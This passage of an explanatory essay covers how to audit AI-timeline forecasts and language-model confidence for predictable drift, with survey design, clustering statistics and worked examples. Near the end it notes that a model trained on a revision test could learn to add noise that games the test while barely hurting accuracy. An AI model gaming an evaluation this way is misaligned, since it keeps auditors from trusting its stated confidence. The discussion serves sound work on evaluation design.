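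By the end, their average confidence had fallen to 65%. Another of Li and colleagues' comparisons doesn't show such a fall. Final confidence was 15 points higher than the average over the first 70% of each attempt for correct answers, and six points lower for incorrect ones. Because about a third of the answers were correct, those changes nearly cancel out. The two comparisons use different baselines, so the size of the overall drift depends on which one an auditor chooses.

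### Better signals and training

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 38 kinds of task and asked them to rate their answers from 1 to 10 on seven measures, including confidence, effort and ability. Effort and ability ratings often predicted failure better than confidence ratings did, and effort ratings were less optimistic. Effort was most useful for reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence were more useful for recalling facts.

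On average, the best of the seven ratings improved the AUROC by between 0.07 and 0.10, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. This overstates the likely benefit, because confidence is one of the seven, so the best of them can never do worse than confidence. Most of the ratings also came after the answer, so they provide little evidence about drift. A drift test would have to convert effort into a probability, using the success rates on earlier tasks with the same rating. It would also have to use the same conversion at every step, since fitting a new one each time would force the average probability to match the success rate and hide any drift.

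Training can also make a model's confidence more accurate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, for stating probabilities at each step that matched the eventual outcome. In a simulated household, the model's calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and its success rate did not fall. But a calibration error pooled over all steps can miss drift, because early estimates that are too low can cancel out later ones that are too high.

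The model mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and it could often tell from the first step. It was much worse at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task. A high AUROC can hide this weakness because tasks differ in difficulty and failed attempts often run longer. In recordings from three environments, the step number and the length of the model's output predicted success with an AUROC of about 0.8 or higher, without using the model's stated confidence. Hathidara therefore also compared attempts at the same task at the same step, so that neither difficulty nor the number of steps could predict the outcome.

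## Running an audit and reading its result

Researchers can run a language model on the same task hundreds of times, but auditors of AI timelines have only one history to work with, so they have to make most of their decisions before collecting the first forecast.

### Before the first forecast

The wording of the question has to stay the same throughout, which is easy to get wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its spring 2026 survey describes AGI as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote describes it as AI that beats top human performance. If a panel answered one version in spring and the other in autumn, it would seem to have revised its forecasts even if its views had not changed.

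The auditor should also set the dates in advance, ask everyone on each date, and record an unchanged forecast as a revision of zero, because people who publish whenever they like tend to do so after changing their minds. Each round should be short, because news can arrive during it. METR's Mythos result came out three days before the institute's survey closed, so the last people to answer could have seen it. Recording the time of each answer lets the auditor separate those people from the rest.

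An audit should include only people who answer in every round, because the average can change when people join or drop out, even if nobody revises a forecast.

Panellists should give probabilities for several fixed years instead of a single date. In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they would, the median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Someone who gave all of these answers would have overall probabilities of 20%, 40% and 60% by those years. If she later cut the 80% to 60% and left the rest alone, her median date on that assumption would still be 2050, so an audit of the dates alone would not show that her overall probability of AGI by then had fallen from 40% to 30%.

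To measure noise, the auditor can ask some panellists the same question again a few days later, mixed in with other questions. If no news has arrived, the two answers differ only by random error, and half the average squared difference estimates the variance of that error. Suppose revisions have a standard deviation of 20 points and neighbouring revisions correlate at −0.25, which looks like overreaction. If the differences between repeated answers have a standard deviation of 14 points, the noise has a standard deviation of about 10 points, which is enough to produce the whole correlation.

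Asking twice can also separate noise from short-lived overreaction, which the corrections that Akke and colleagues used for language models can't do. Someone who overreacted to last week's news will probably still be overreacting a few days later, whereas a random error will have changed. But some people will remember their first answer and repeat it, which will make the noise look smaller than it is.

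The auditor should choose the test before seeing the data, specifying the statistic, the period it covers and the years whose probabilities it uses. There are many ways to test the martingale property, and an auditor who tries 20 independent tests at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant violation even if the forecaster is flawless.

### Outcomes and held-out revisions

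Since AGI may be decades away, the panel should also forecast questions that will resolve within a year or two. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, suggests using such questions to check for sluggishness by comparing people's first forecasts with their later ones. If a forecaster starts out well calibrated but updates too slowly on news, her later forecasts will become increasingly underconfident. For example, events might happen 70% of the time when her first forecast is 70%, but 80% of the time when her fourth forecast is 70%. This comparison requires a long record across many questions. Lewis guesses that weaker forecasters more often have the opposite faults of overconfidence and overreaction to recent news.

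A pattern should also predict revisions that the auditor didn't use to find it. The auditor can estimate the slope on earlier rounds, then check whether it predicts later revisions better than forecasting no change. The held-back revisions have to come from different dates, not just from different people on the same dates, because people who read the same news will show the same chance pattern. Slopes that look reliable in one period can disappear in the next. *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable …* reports that, among 24 professional inflation forecasters, the slopes from regressing forecast errors on revisions were unstable for individual forecasters.

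### Two hundred people and five waves

Suppose 200 people forecast the probability of AGI by 2040 in five waves, six months apart. Each person makes four revisions, which give three pairs of neighbouring revisions, so the auditor has 600 pairs in total. That is far more than the 87 calculated earlier as necessary to detect a correlation of 0.3. If the pairs were independent, the standard error of the correlation would be about 0.04.

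They aren't independent, because a major model release between two waves moves many of the 200 forecasts together. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, give a formula for how much this matters. If each cluster contains M observations, and any two observations in it have a correlation of ρ, the true variance of an estimate is larger than the usual formula implies by a factor of

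1 + (M − 1)ρ

Here each cluster is a pair of neighbouring revision dates, and M is 200. Suppose any two people's revisions on the same date have a correlation of 0.5. The test multiplies each person's neighbouring revisions together, and any two people's products for the same pair of dates have a correlation of 0.5 squared, or 0.25. The factor is then 1 + 199 × 0.25, or about 51, so the 600 pairs provide only as much information as about 12 independent ones. The standard error is 0.29 instead of 0.04. An auditor who used 0.04 would wrongly reject efficiency well over half the time.

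| Design | Pairs of revisions | Equivalent independent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people, 5 waves | 600 | 12 |
| 2,000 people, 5 waves | 6,000 | 12 |
| 200 people, 10 waves | 1,600 | 32 |
| 200 people, 25 waves | 4,600 | 91 |

Each extra wave adds about four independent pairs, while recruiting ten times as many people adds almost nothing. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 would take about 25 waves, or two years if the panel answered every month. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its panel monthly, but with different questions each time. It first repeated a question in the 2026 survey.

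Experiments on language models have the same problem. Akke and colleagues had thousands of reasoning texts but only seven datasets. When comparing performance, they therefore treated seven as the effective sample size and calculated uncertainty by resampling the datasets first, then the models and runs within them.

### Uncertainty by person and by date

One person's revisions may also be related to one another, for example because she is noisier than most. The usual solution is two-way clustering, in which the auditor calculates the variance twice, once allowing for links within each person's record and once allowing for links within each date, then adds the two results and subtracts the part counted twice.

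An audit needs many people and many dates. *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021) quotes rules of thumb of about 30 to 42 clusters, or perhaps 20 if they are equal in size, so three pairs of dates are far too few. MacKinnon and colleagues note that researchers commonly compare the result with a t distribution whose degrees of freedom are one less than the number of clusters. With three clusters, an estimate must then be at least 4.3 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. At the typical standard error of 0.29, the correlation would have to be about 1.25, but correlations cannot exceed 1.

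Some dates also contribute more than others. A wave that follows an event like the release of ChatGPT may contain most of the movement in the whole record. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate with each cluster, here a date, left out in turn. If the correlation disappears when the auditor leaves out one date, it reflects that date and is little evidence of how the panel usually revises.

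Standard two-way clustering also assumes that shocks on different dates are unrelated. Chiang, Hansen and Sasaki (2022), in *Standard Errors for Two-Way Clustering with Serially Correlated Time Effects*, show that this is often false. In a panel of 727 firms from 1981 to 2001, the shared yearly effects in two financial measures had autocorrelations of 0.43 and 0.47. Their correction accounts for correlation between nearby dates, with less weight on dates further apart. An audit of forecast errors needs a similar correction because one late surprise enters the error of every earlier forecast. An audit of revisions should need it less, since news that forecasters couldn't predict is unrelated from one date to the next. The correction could still matter if some panellists hear the news a wave later than others.

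These choices can determine the result of an audit. Keane and Runkle (1990), in *Testing the Rationality of Price Forecasts*, did not reject rationality for a panel of professional forecasters, unlike most researchers before them. One of several reasons they gave for the difference was that they had allowed for errors that were correlated across forecasters. Later economists disputed the result because the tests had left out public data that the forecasters could have used.

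Subtracting each date's average revision from everyone's revisions fully removes the effect of shared news only if the news moves everyone equally. MacKinnon and colleagues compare the unequal case to a classroom where a good teacher helps some pupils more than others, so the pupils' results remain related even after subtracting the class average. A new model could likewise shift the forecast of someone who expects AGI in 2030 much more than that of someone who expects it in 2080.

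Subtracting the average also removes any drift that the whole panel shares, so the test can't detect it. The test can still show whether people who revised more than the rest of the panel last time do so again, and 200 people provide much more evidence about that.

### From a pattern to its causes

Chang and colleagues warned against inferring smoothing or overreaction from the sign of a correlation alone. Several causes can produce the same pattern, and the auditor needs different evidence in each case to tell them apart.

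| Pattern | Possible causes | What helps to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions tend to continue (positive autocorrelation) | Smoothing, old forecasts in a pool, or a chance run of similar news | Individual forecasts and more dates |
| Revisions tend to reverse (negative autocorrelation) | Overreaction, passing hunches, or noise in the answers | Asking twice |
| No clear correlation | Efficiency, anchoring to a fixed value, smoothing hidden by noise, or too few dates | Outcomes, revisions two steps apart, and the width of the confidence interval |
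| Average revision not zero | Slow response to news, reasonable starting beliefs that proved wrong, the passage of time, or chance | Probabilities for fixed years, and new questions on the same subject |

The third row causes the most trouble for AI forecasts. With 200 people and five waves, an estimated correlation of exactly zero would have a 95% interval from about −0.57 to +0.57, even before allowing for the small number of dates. That range includes the correlation expected from the smoother who closes only half of the gap each time, so an auditor could correctly report "no evidence of smoothing" without having ruled out smoothing as strong as hers.

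### The forecaster who never revises

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2040 and repeats that number in every wave. Her average revision is zero, and so is her excess movement, because her forecasts show no movement and no loss of uncertainty. Neither the Martingale Score nor Nordhaus's regression can be calculated from this record alone, because her beliefs and revisions never vary. If she gave different probabilities to many questions and never changed them, her Martingale Score would be zero. These tests provide no evidence against her while the question is open.

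She may pass after it resolves, too. Suppose she gives 20% to many such questions and a fifth of the events happen. On those, her forecast finally moves by 80 points, and on the others it moves by 20. Her average movement is

0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16

Her uncertainty at 20% was also 0.16, so she passes the movement test exactly. She is perfectly calibrated too. She could have achieved both results by copying the base rate from a reference book and reading no news for 14 years.

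An audit can catch her on questions with a deadline, because the forecast should usually fall as time passes without the event. If AGI were equally likely to arrive at any moment and had a 20% chance of arriving within 14 years, then after seven years without it, the forecast for the same deadline should be about 10.6%. She could justify keeping it at 20% only if news that made AGI more likely happened to offset each passing year. That might happen on one question but is very unlikely on fifty.

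The auditor can also check whether public information predicts the forecaster's errors. If events happen more often than she forecast just after a benchmark score jumps, she is ignoring the benchmark. Her Brier score would average 0.16, which is worse than the scores of people who used the news. A test based only on her past revisions can't detect this fault because she hasn't made any revisions.

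### Smoothing for the sake of reputation

A forecaster may have reasons to revise slowly even if she knows better. *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?* (Ehrbeck and Waldmann, 1996) studies models in which people can judge a forecaster by the pattern of her forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. She therefore compromises between being accurate and looking like an able forecaster. If able forecasters know more at the start and so have less to revise, she will make her own revisions smaller than they should be.

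Testing forecasts by how they are revised seems to suit AGI forecasts very well, since there is no outcome and an audience has little else to judge. The Good Judgment results have made it widely known that the most accurate people revise in small, frequent steps. A forecaster who wanted to resemble them could split a 20-point revision into four five-point steps. That would cut her movement from 0.04 to 0.01 but make the three revisions after the first easy to predict.

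Ehrbeck and Waldmann found that professional forecasters didn't behave as models of strategic forecasting predicted. The models had them imitating forecasters with small errors, but their biases were typical of forecasters with large errors. Ehrbeck and Waldmann concluded that behavioural explanations fitted the evidence better. An auditor who finds smoothing therefore shouldn't assume that it is strategic. However, their evidence comes from forecasts whose outcomes arrived soon enough for forecasters to be embarrassed by their errors.

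### Adding noise to pass

A forecaster who knows which test is coming can hide her smoothing by adding random errors to her forecasts. Suppose each round of news would move an efficient forecast by about 10 points, and she moves only halfway from her last forecast to the efficient one each time. Her consecutive revisions have a correlation of 0.5, which an auditor could detect with about 31 pairs. If she adds a random error with a standard deviation of about four points to every forecast she publishes, the errors tend to make each revision reverse the one before. This exactly cancels her tendency to keep revising in the same direction, and the measured correlation falls to zero.

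This worsens her Brier score by less than 0.002 on average, so a prize for accuracy would hardly discourage her. Asking her twice wouldn't expose the errors either if she remembered her first number and repeated it.

Comparing revisions two steps apart would still expose her, because they share no random error. But their correlation in this example is only 0.125, so detecting it takes about 500 pairs instead of 31. A simpler defence is to keep the test secret from the forecasters. The auditor can file the plan with a third party before the first wave and publish it after the last. Filing it in advance still prevents the auditor from choosing the test to suit the data.

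Developers who train a model to pass a revision test could accidentally teach it to add noise. One check, proposed by He and colleagues, is whether training on the Martingale Score also improves the Brier score. But a little noise would be hard to catch this way because it barely worsens the Brier score, as with the human forecaster.

### Jumping ahead of the trend

If an audit finds that forecasts keep moving in the same direction, many people on LessWrong would advise the forecasters to "update all the way" at once. Carlsmith makes the most careful case for something like this in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. People often know something in the abstract but change their minds only when they experience it. Soldiers may agree before they leave that the trenches will be terrible, and still come home with a very different view of war. Carlsmith thinks people who expect much better AI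 are in a similar position, and that they can learn now whatever they expect to learn from seeing it.

The arithmetic limits how far they should jump. In one of Carlsmith's examples, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that the next major model will be frighteningly capable. She would then put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and otherwise at 10%. Her estimate today should be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

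If her current estimate is 20%, she should raise it to 42%. Raising it to 50% would ignore the one-in-five chance that the model performs worse than she hopes.

A line fitted to past revisions has no such limit. In 2023, a commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* plotted the platform's forecasts for the harder AGI question and found that the forecast date was moving 5.5 years closer each year. If that continued, the forecast date would meet the current date on 9 October 2025. When the commenter used only forecasts made since the start of 2022, the rate was 16 years per year and the two dates met on 31 October 2023. Both days passed without AGI. Another commenter saw in the same chart one steep revision in early 2022 followed by a noisy, roughly flat line, which gives no trend to extrapolate.

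In the same discussion, the commenter defended people who waited against critics who thought everyone should have expected GPT-4, since people with early access to its predecessors had known for years what was coming. The commenter argued that, to outsiders, this news had sounded as breathless as the promotion of cryptocurrency scams. Until the public could use the models, it had no good way to tell them from IBM's Watson, which had also been promoted with great promises. On this view, the public was responding to evidence only a few months old.

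A better objection to jumping ahead is that the revisions may already have gone too far. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* accepts that the advice is sometimes right, such as when someone has relied on one particular obstacle to dangerous AI and that obstacle has gone. But a reply to the post describes a person who moves a little towards a belief each time she hears that others have adopted it. If the converts all read the same evidence, she is counting it again with every conversion.

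Suppose she starts at 10%, and a technical report she can't follow should multiply her odds by four, which would take her to 31%. She doesn't know the report exists. Five colleagues read it and change their minds one after another, and she doubles her odds each time.

| Colleagues who have changed their minds | Her belief | Belief the report justifies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 31% |
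| 2 | 31% | 31% |
| 3 | 47% | 31% |
| 4 | 64% | 31% |
| 5 | 78% | 31% |

Her five revisions all went in the same direction, so her record looks like a smoother's. Someone who extrapolated from it would tell her to move to 90% or higher, but she should go back to 31%. Some of the movement in AI timelines may well have happened the same way, since the forecasters who revised in early 2026 were reading much of the same news and, in many cases, one another's work.

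Outcomes on other questions would help the auditor tell the two apart, because a smoother ends up underconfident and someone who counts evidence repeatedly ends up overconfident. Without outcomes, the auditor can ask each person what changed their mind. If 20 people name the same METR result, it should count only once, but their agreement is stronger evidence if they each name something different.

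Even if the cause is smoothing, the jump should usually be modest. As the error regression showed, a smoother with a slope of b still has to move by b / (1 − b) times her last revision. After a move of eight years, a slope of 0.5 justifies moving another eight, but a slope of 0.1, the rough estimate for busy Metaculus questions, would justify moving less than one.
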